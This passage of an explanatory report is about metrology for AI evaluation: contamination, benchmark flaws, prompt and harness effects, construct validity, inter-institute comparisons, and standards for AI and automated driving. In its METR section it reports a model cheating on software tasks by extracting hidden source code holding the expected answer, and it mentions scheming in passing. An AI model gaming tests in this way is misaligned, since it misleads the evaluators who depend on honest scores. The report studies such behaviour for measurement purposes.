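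Another fault, *contamination*, raises scores. The problems and their solutions are public, so models can learn them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not clearly request, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced the parameter. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by about as much in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. This does not show that contamination caused the rise, because earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

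OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while software engineers found 249 broken (34.1%). The difference between the two counts measures how reproducible such an audit is.

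Some of the broken tasks are too easy, because weak tests accept incomplete solutions. The best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%). If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some faults therefore raise the score and others lower it, and the total error depends on the model.

Removing faulty problems reduces precision only slightly. Without the 82 in SWE-bench Verified, the sampling uncertainty of a score of 80% would be 2.0 points instead of 1.8. Old scores would need recalculating, which is easy if the individual answers are available. However, the auditors did not check the other 362 problems as thoroughly, and problems that models solve are more likely to have tests that are too lenient.

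### Operating conditions for a language model

A data sheet for a language model or an *agent* (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps) would also need to state operating conditions. The table gives invented entries for a coding agent.

| Condition | Entry for the agent | Nearest counterpart for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Instructions in English, with up to one typing error in 20 words | Weather and light |
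| Tools | Command line and code search, no internet | Which sensors the car has |
| Time and cost | At most two hours and $10 per task | Time left before the car must brake |
| Memory | Full history up to a set length, then a summary | Tracking software that fills gaps between frames |
| Scoring rule | All hidden tests pass, and cheating counts as failure | Rectangles must overlap by at least half |

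Changing any of these entries can change the score. For example, an agent might solve 40% of its tasks within half an hour and 60% within two hours, so its score depends on the time limit as well as the model. A score reported without these entries is incomplete, just as a miss rate is incomplete without the distance and visibility at which it was measured.

### Prompt wording

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, distinguishes two kinds of repetition. Running the same prompt again tests repeatability in the computational sense, while changing the instructions or the order of the answers tests how robust the measurement procedure is.

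*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reworded six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. It tested six open-weight models and two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. The table shows how many percentage points each commercial model lost with the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

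| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, odd spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These losses are larger than many of the differences that developers announce between models. They are slightly exaggerated, because the lowest of several scores tends to be below average even if the changes have no effect. Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because even a swap between two nearly equal models counts.

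The variance of a model's answers has two parts, one from the questions and one from their wording. Suppose a model always answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, always misses 10, and gets the other 20 right in half of their wordings. Its average accuracy is 80%, and the total variance of a right-or-wrong answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Wording matters only for the 20 unstable questions, each of which has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Wording therefore contributes 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 31% of the total variance.

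In the study, this share was more than about 25% for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the open-weight ones. These figures are upper limits because each model answered each version only once, so they also include any random variation between runs.

Thakur and colleagues tested eight smaller open-weight models on an average of 20 rewordings per problem. One model, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, 38.2% in every wording and 99.2% in at least one. The 38.2% is less alarming than it looks, because a model with an independent 5% chance of failing each version would pass all 21 versions of a problem only 34% of the time (0.95²¹). The figure also falls as the number of rewordings grows, so it is hard to interpret without that number. For most users, a better measure is the average accuracy over wordings they are likely to type,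 together with the spread.

### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The foundation used two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The table shows four of the six effort settings in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

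| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, switching from Standard to Provider Adapter adds 36 points. The effect of effort also depends on the harness, with scores changing by up to 45 points in Standard but by only 3 in Provider Adapter. Nearly every Provider Adapter score is close to 100%, so the benchmark has almost no resolution left for comparing strong models in that harness.

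OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages when the history became too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was testing its own model, and it did not report a separate score for each setting.

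Press reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol, but it gained the other 37 points only with a different harness.

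OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings it recommends for its products, since these best match real use. ARC Prize keeps a common minimal harness so that it can compare models from different companies, and now publishes scores from both setups. This is sensible because the two scores measure different things. The common harness is like the reference operating conditions of a physical instrument. A company that wants to use a model needs to know how it scores under the company's own operating conditions.

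A harness can also change over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent results page that labels the benchmark "Flawed", warns that its harness was significantly upgraded in February 2026. Epoch AI also uses only 484 of the 500 problems. An evaluator can separate progress in models from changes in the harness by running some older models in both versions.

### When the scoring rule changes the answer

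Even when the harness stays the same, the result can depend on how evaluators interpret the model's behaviour. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

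| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval for the usual rule extends only to 40 hours, so it excludes both other estimates. Such an interval reflects chance variation under one scoring rule but not the choice of rule, which causes what JCGM calls definitional uncertainty.

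METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Its usual rule is still the most defensible for measuring programming ability, since finding the answer key does not demonstrate that ability. But the rule may underestimate the model's ability if the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator would have to vary both to measure the effect.

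### Does the test measure the property it names?

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Welty and colleagues note that metrology does not define validity and that the idea is more developed in psychology. Keller and colleagues list how to establish construct validity as an open question for AI measurement.

WS353 has doubtful construct validity as a test of similarity. The original raters gave "Arafat" and "peace" a score of 6.73, although a politician and peace are not similar things. They were probably rating how strongly the two words are associated. A program could therefore score well by detecting which words appear together, without distinguishing association from similarity.

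What a benchmark measures can also change as models improve. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for more than half of the variance on two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA. They suggest that many models now have similar knowledge of the material, so the scores increasingly reflect tolerance of awkward wording. Similarly, a contaminated benchmark measures exposure to the answers. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It says that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove this ability, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

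Evaluators can check validity by measuring the same property in different ways and comparing the results. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, applies this check to machine-learning models used as measuring instruments. Two simple models estimated air temperature from different but overlapping sets of sensors. They had similar average errors on later data and similar results in tests of confidence and resistance to noise, but the difference between their readings changed systematically with the temperature.

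In an invented example, model A reads 1 °C too high in cold weather and 1 °C too low in hot weather, and model B does the reverse. Their average squared errors are equal, but when the temperature rises from 0 °C to 30 °C, A shows a rise of 28 °C and B a rise of 32 °C.

Žliobaitė calls a measurement stable if all models that legitimately result from the same learning process give approximately the same value for the same observation. Accuracy, calibration of confidence and robustness do not guarantee *measurement stability*, because two models can do well on each and still disagree. To test stability, researchers have to train several models and compare their outputs.

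Žliobaitė argues that a disagreement between two models means the measurement is not well defined, not that one model is right and the other wrong. This goes too far for temperature, because comparison with a reference thermometer would show each model's error at each temperature. The argument is stronger for properties without a reference, such as the quality of an essay. Language models now often grade other models' answers, and two such graders could agree equally well with people on average but favour different kinds of answer.

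Thakur and colleagues made a useful check of this kind by replacing the language models that wrote the rewordings, confirmed that the answers had not changed and graded the results. The average share of problems that a tested model solved in the original wording but failed in at least one rewording fell from 45.9% to 34.0%, a change much larger than their intervals for chance. The ranking of the tested models by this measure barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.98, so it seems trustworthy, but the size of the effect depends partly on the instrument. They did not compare the language models' judgements with those of people.

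### Is AI evaluation more like psychology than physics?

Two one-metre rods laid end to end measure two metres, but mathematical ability doesn't add up this way and can't be measured directly. Psychologists infer abilities from the answers to many questions, and benchmarks work in much the same way. Perrier argues that AI needs both physical metrology, for the hardware, and methods from psychology, for behaviour such as *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

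Some properties may not fit on a single scale. Perrier draws on the representational theory of measurement, in which numbers have to preserve a relation such as "at least as capable as". Suppose three models, P, Q and R, rank in that order in coding, but Q, R, P in mathematics and R, P, Q in law. If the more capable of two models is the one that ranks higher in most subjects, then P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P. No three numbers can represent that relation, so an evaluator has to report the subjects separately or choose weights for them.

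*Item response theory*, a standard method in psychological testing, estimates ability and difficulty together. In its simplest form, the probability that someone with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

1/(1 + exp(b − θ)).

The probability of a correct answer is 50% if a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, and 73% if its ability is one unit higher. Once evaluators have estimated the difficulties from many models' answers, they can compare models that answered different questions. METR's time horizon uses a similar idea but measures difficulty in a unit that is easier to understand, the time a skilled person needs.

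The formula assumes that only ability and difficulty affect the answer. Wording also affects it, but evaluators could perhaps treat wording as part of a question's difficulty, because Thakur and colleagues found that largely the same rewordings cause the most failures across models. Contamination is harder to include, because a question that is nearly impossible for other models is easy for one trained on the solution.

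The comparison with psychology accurately describes how evaluators infer abilities, but it encourages them to generalise too far. A person who does well in a mathematics exam can usually solve the same problems when they are slightly reworded, but Phi-4 often could not. CSET's study of image classifiers likewise found little connection between different aspects of reliability.

Evaluators also have more control than psychologists. People remember questions and get tired, but an evaluator can restart the same model from the same state thousands of times and change one setting, as ARC Prize did with its harnesses. The difficulties of measurement in psychology therefore don't justify omitting the operating conditions or the uncertainty from an AI test result. Those two are enough to support a claim that a model solves 80% of 500 stated problems in a stated harness, but a claim that the model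 is a good programmer also needs evidence of validity, such as agreement with other programming tests and with the quality of its code in use.

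## Standards, laws and metrology institutes

Two laboratories can each state their harness, conditions and uncertainty and still get different results for the same model. Physical metrology keeps such differences small and known through written procedures, reference objects with known values, accredited laboratories, and comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same object. All of these exist for shop scales, but only parts of them exist for AI systems.

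| | Weighing instrument | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | Prescribes the loads, the temperatures and the permissible errors | Lists the decisions an evaluator must make, but leaves most of them open |
| Reference object | Certified test weights | Public test sets, usually without a stated uncertainty for the labels |
| Accredited laboratories | Routine | Possible where an agreed test method exists |
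| Comparison between laboratories | Routine | A small trial in 2024, followed by further joint exercises |

Accreditation means that an outside body, such as UKAS in Britain, has checked, usually under ISO/IEC 17025, that a laboratory can carry out a particular test competently. The accreditor needs an agreed method to check against, so accreditation tends to come after written procedures exist.

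### Three institutes test one model

Engineers call a comparison between laboratories a *round robin*. BSI's *Guidance on how to conduct round robin tests* uses round robins to determine repeatability within each laboratory and reproducibility between laboratories. According to NIST, the design choices include which laboratories take part, how often each repeats the measurement, and how stable the test object is.

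A language model with published parameters is an unusually stable object, because every laboratory can have an identical copy. In October and November 2024, the government AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B on public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these results:

| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), accuracy | Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), F1 score |
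|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 |

The F1 score is low if the model's answer either includes wrong words or leaves out right ones.

In the mathematics test, GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning. The first results still differed by up to 6.5 points. The test has 1,319 problems, so the gap between Singapore and the US was nearly seven times its sampling uncertainty. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long that text could be.

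The corrected scores agree well, but this is weaker evidence of reproducibility than it seems. Laboratories in a round robin normally submit their results before seeing anyone else's. Here, the teams looked for faults because the scores disagreed, and they would have had no reason to look for a fault that lowered all three scores equally. The standard deviation of the three scores was 3.4 points before the correction and 0.9 after it. The 3.4-point figure is a better guide to how much scores might vary between laboratories working alone, though three laboratories are too few to estimate this precisely.

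The reading-comprehension results, by contrast, differ by 9.4 points because the teams prompted the model differently. The US team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. The UK and Singapore teams both gave basic instructions, the UK with no examples and Singapore with four. These were different operating conditions, not mistakes, so debugging could not make the scores agree. The teams found it more informative to report how scores varied across prompting strategies.

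Later exercises tested agents. The EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity part of the network's third joint test, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The UK's AI Security Institute reports that, in the part on safety in different languages, agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tests. The best rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks. The exercises used different models and topics, so the drop only roughly indicates that agents are harder to make safe. These figures compare languages and models, and do not measure how closely two institutes would agree on the same test.

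A round robin for the pedestrian detector would be harder to organise, because each laboratory would also have to reproduce the same weather. Even the two European rain facilities produced different amounts of rain at the same setting.

### A written procedure that leaves choices open

The network now has ten members (nine countries and the EU) and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). In July 2026 it published a guide to automated tests of language models, and the AI Security Institute (2026) presents the guide as part of a shared international approach to evaluation.

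NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators start by writing down why they are testing and what they do and do not intend to measure. This is close to defining a measurand. Evaluators should then justify their choice of benchmark, check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample, and document every change they make to the prompts.

The guide requires the same scoring criteria for every model but not always the same prompts. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do may tune the prompt to that model, while one who wants to test a particular prompt should keep it fixed. This is reasonable, since a prompt that suits one model can make another look worse than it is. But two laboratories could both follow the guide and still get reading comprehension scores that differ by 9 points, although their reports would explain the difference.

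The guide does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, the design of new tests or the interpretation of results. It also leaves open whether versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* introduces a separate list of practices the network's members agree on and questions they have not settled.

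### Reference data that wear out

A *reference material* is a substance with a certified property, such as steel with a known carbon content. A laboratory that measures the wrong carbon content for this steel knows that its own procedure is at fault. Llama-3.1 405B could serve the same purpose for mathematics tests. If a new laboratory gave the model the same eight examples and got 90% instead of about 96%, it would know to check how its software extracts the answers.

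For the pedestrian detector, the equivalent would be a set of images for which surveyors had measured every pedestrian's position and stated the uncertainty. The rectangles that annotators draw are a weaker reference, because they depend on one company's labelling instructions.

Unlike steel reference materials, test data also become less useful through contamination, which happens when models are trained on them. NAAIMES recommends keeping the questions or answers private to reduce this risk, but outsiders then cannot check the labels. An independent institute can hold the data and run developers' software on them. NIST has done this for years with face-recognition algorithms, using images that the developers never see. NPL also tests facial recognition for the police and reports how its performance varies between demographic groups.

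### What the institutes are doing

The UK has given metrology the most explicit role. NPL announced the Centre for AI Measurement on 29 January 2026 and launched it on 10 November. The contract notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the contract at £10.5 million excluding VAT over an estimated four years from April 2026, or about £2.6 million a year. Under the contract, NPL must support new testing tools, study performance measures (especially for highly capable systems), help companies validate assurance products and coordinate the sector.

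NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* promises methods for defining what a test measures and for quantifying its uncertainty. The launch programme included two short talks on measurement protocols. A month earlier, the Centre was still choosing which problems to address first. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explains that a call for evidence, which closed on 9 October, would help it decide. The call asked companies, regulators and users which properties they need to test but cannot.

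NIST's Metrology Center is an online catalogue of metrics and test methods. Anyone can propose an entry, and reviewers discuss it in public. NIST states that it has not necessarily endorsed or validated the methods listed. One listed metric, "change in performance accuracy", is the difference in accuracy between clean and adversarial inputs. The definition does not specify how strong the adversarial changes should be, so two laboratories could use it correctly and get very different numbers. The entry for the ARC-AGI benchmarks likewise does not specify a harness, although GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on which one was used. The catalogue helps people find methods, but they need a more detailed procedure to compare results.

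In France, the national metrology laboratory, LNE, tests AI systems and, since 2021, has certified the processes companies use to design, develop, evaluate and maintain them. The certificate shows that a company works in an orderly way, but not that its systems reach a given level of performance, such as a detector missing fewer than 2% of pedestrians. LNE is also part of INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and security that the government set up in 2025. China issued a guideline on AI metrology in May 2026.

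The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable AI models, is also working on how companies develop them. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argues that AI has progressed faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that some risks now appear during development. The institute sets out the technical practices it considers most urgent. It hopes they will later inform formal standards, but does not want to make the practices compulsory.

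The institute could not do so anyway, because it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They also credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Voluntary access is a particular weakness for comparisons between laboratories, because several institutes need the same version of a model at the same time, and the company can refuse any of them.

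### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, but gives no figure. Providers must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and robustness, in effect a list of influence quantities.

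Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives metrologists a modest role. It requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. These are meant to establish how to measure an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but the Act's duties can apply before any such method exists.

An amending law that came into force in July 2026 has postponed those duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

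Article 15 does not apply directly to the pedestrian detector because cars have their own EU approval rules. The AI Act only requires the Commission to take Article 15 and related requirements into account when it writes new approval rules. General-purpose language models are also outside Article 15 unless they form part of a high-risk system. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable of these models. According to NAAIMES, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility.

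### UN rules on automated driving

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision by the driver. One of its pass marks is that, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must detect road users at least 46 metres ahead. A test laboratory checks this distance on a track. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car travelling at 60 km/h stops in about 28 metres.

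The regulation is much less exact about bad weather. The manufacturer must describe how the system recognises conditions that shorten its detection range and how it then responds, such as by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. The regulation sets no required detection range for a given fog density or rain rate.

A broader set of UN rules would cover automated driving systems in general. The responsible working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum for a vote in June. Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation, so a text adopted in June could not be in force by November. The draft requires the manufacturer to describe the operational design domain of each driving feature. The system must recognise when it is leaving that domain and respond safely. Overall, it must be at least as safe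 as a competent and careful human driver, a demanding standard that is not expressed as a miss rate.

The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles suggest, in a footnote, an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Manufacturers may use a different criterion if they can justify it. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this rate from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 3.4 years for a thousand cars driving day and night.

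### Standards without pass marks

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any application. Part 1 (2021) surveys the available methods. Part 2 (2023) describes how to use mathematical proof, for example to show that no change within a stated limit alters a network's answer. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in June 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies only to road vehicles. It extends the industry's existing safety standards to components that use AI. Manufacturers who follow it derive the requirements for such a component from what the whole vehicle needs to be safe. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must convert into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

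| Document | Status in November 2026 | Pass mark for accuracy or robustness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None; the level must be "appropriate" |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | 46 m detection range at up to 60 km/h |
| UN rules on automated driving systems | Not yet in force | No figure; at least as safe as a competent, careful driver |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Parts 1 and 2 published | None; the evaluator sets any threshold |
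| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | None; the manufacturer derives the requirements |

### Is it too early for standards?

A standard written too early can make a poor measure compulsory. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified within two years of creating it, whereas ISO normally reviews a standard only every five years. If a law had required a minimum score on that benchmark, developers would have had to keep improving their results on tests that reject correct solutions. A standard could also make permanent a related bias that NAAIMES warns of, in which evaluators choose properties that software can grade easily over the ones they care about.

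Waiting also has drawbacks. If two laboratories' scores for the same model and benchmark can differ by 6.5 points, a buyer cannot use their published scores to choose between two models that are 3 points apart. A regulator has the same difficulty deciding whether a provider's declared accuracy is "appropriate". Companies can also choose whichever procedure gives them the best score.

The first worry applies mainly to standards that name a benchmark or set a fixed score, while a shared way of reporting results would address much of the second. Institutes could already require every test report to state the measurand, operating conditions, exact software versions and uncertainty, and to include the individual answers. These requirements do not depend on a benchmark that may be obsolete in two years. They would not make the Singapore and US scores agree, but they would let a third laboratory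 find out why the scores differ.

Metrologists also have long experience of replacing standards. The metre was once the length of a metal bar, then a number of wavelengths of light, and since 1983 the distance light travels in a fixed fraction of a second. Metrologists made each new definition agree with the old one as closely as they could measure, so old results remained usable. AI evaluators could do something similar by running the old and new versions of a benchmark on the same models for a time and publishing both scores.

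A company could follow reporting rules and still have a bad detector, as long as it described the detector accurately. Where people can be hurt, regulators eventually need pass marks as well, and these stay useful longest when they are based on the harm they are meant to prevent. For example, a required detection range in metres follows from a car's stopping distance, so it still applies when a new network replaces the old one. Regulation 157 lacks a required detection range in fog of a stated density, even though calibrated visibility meters can already measure that density.
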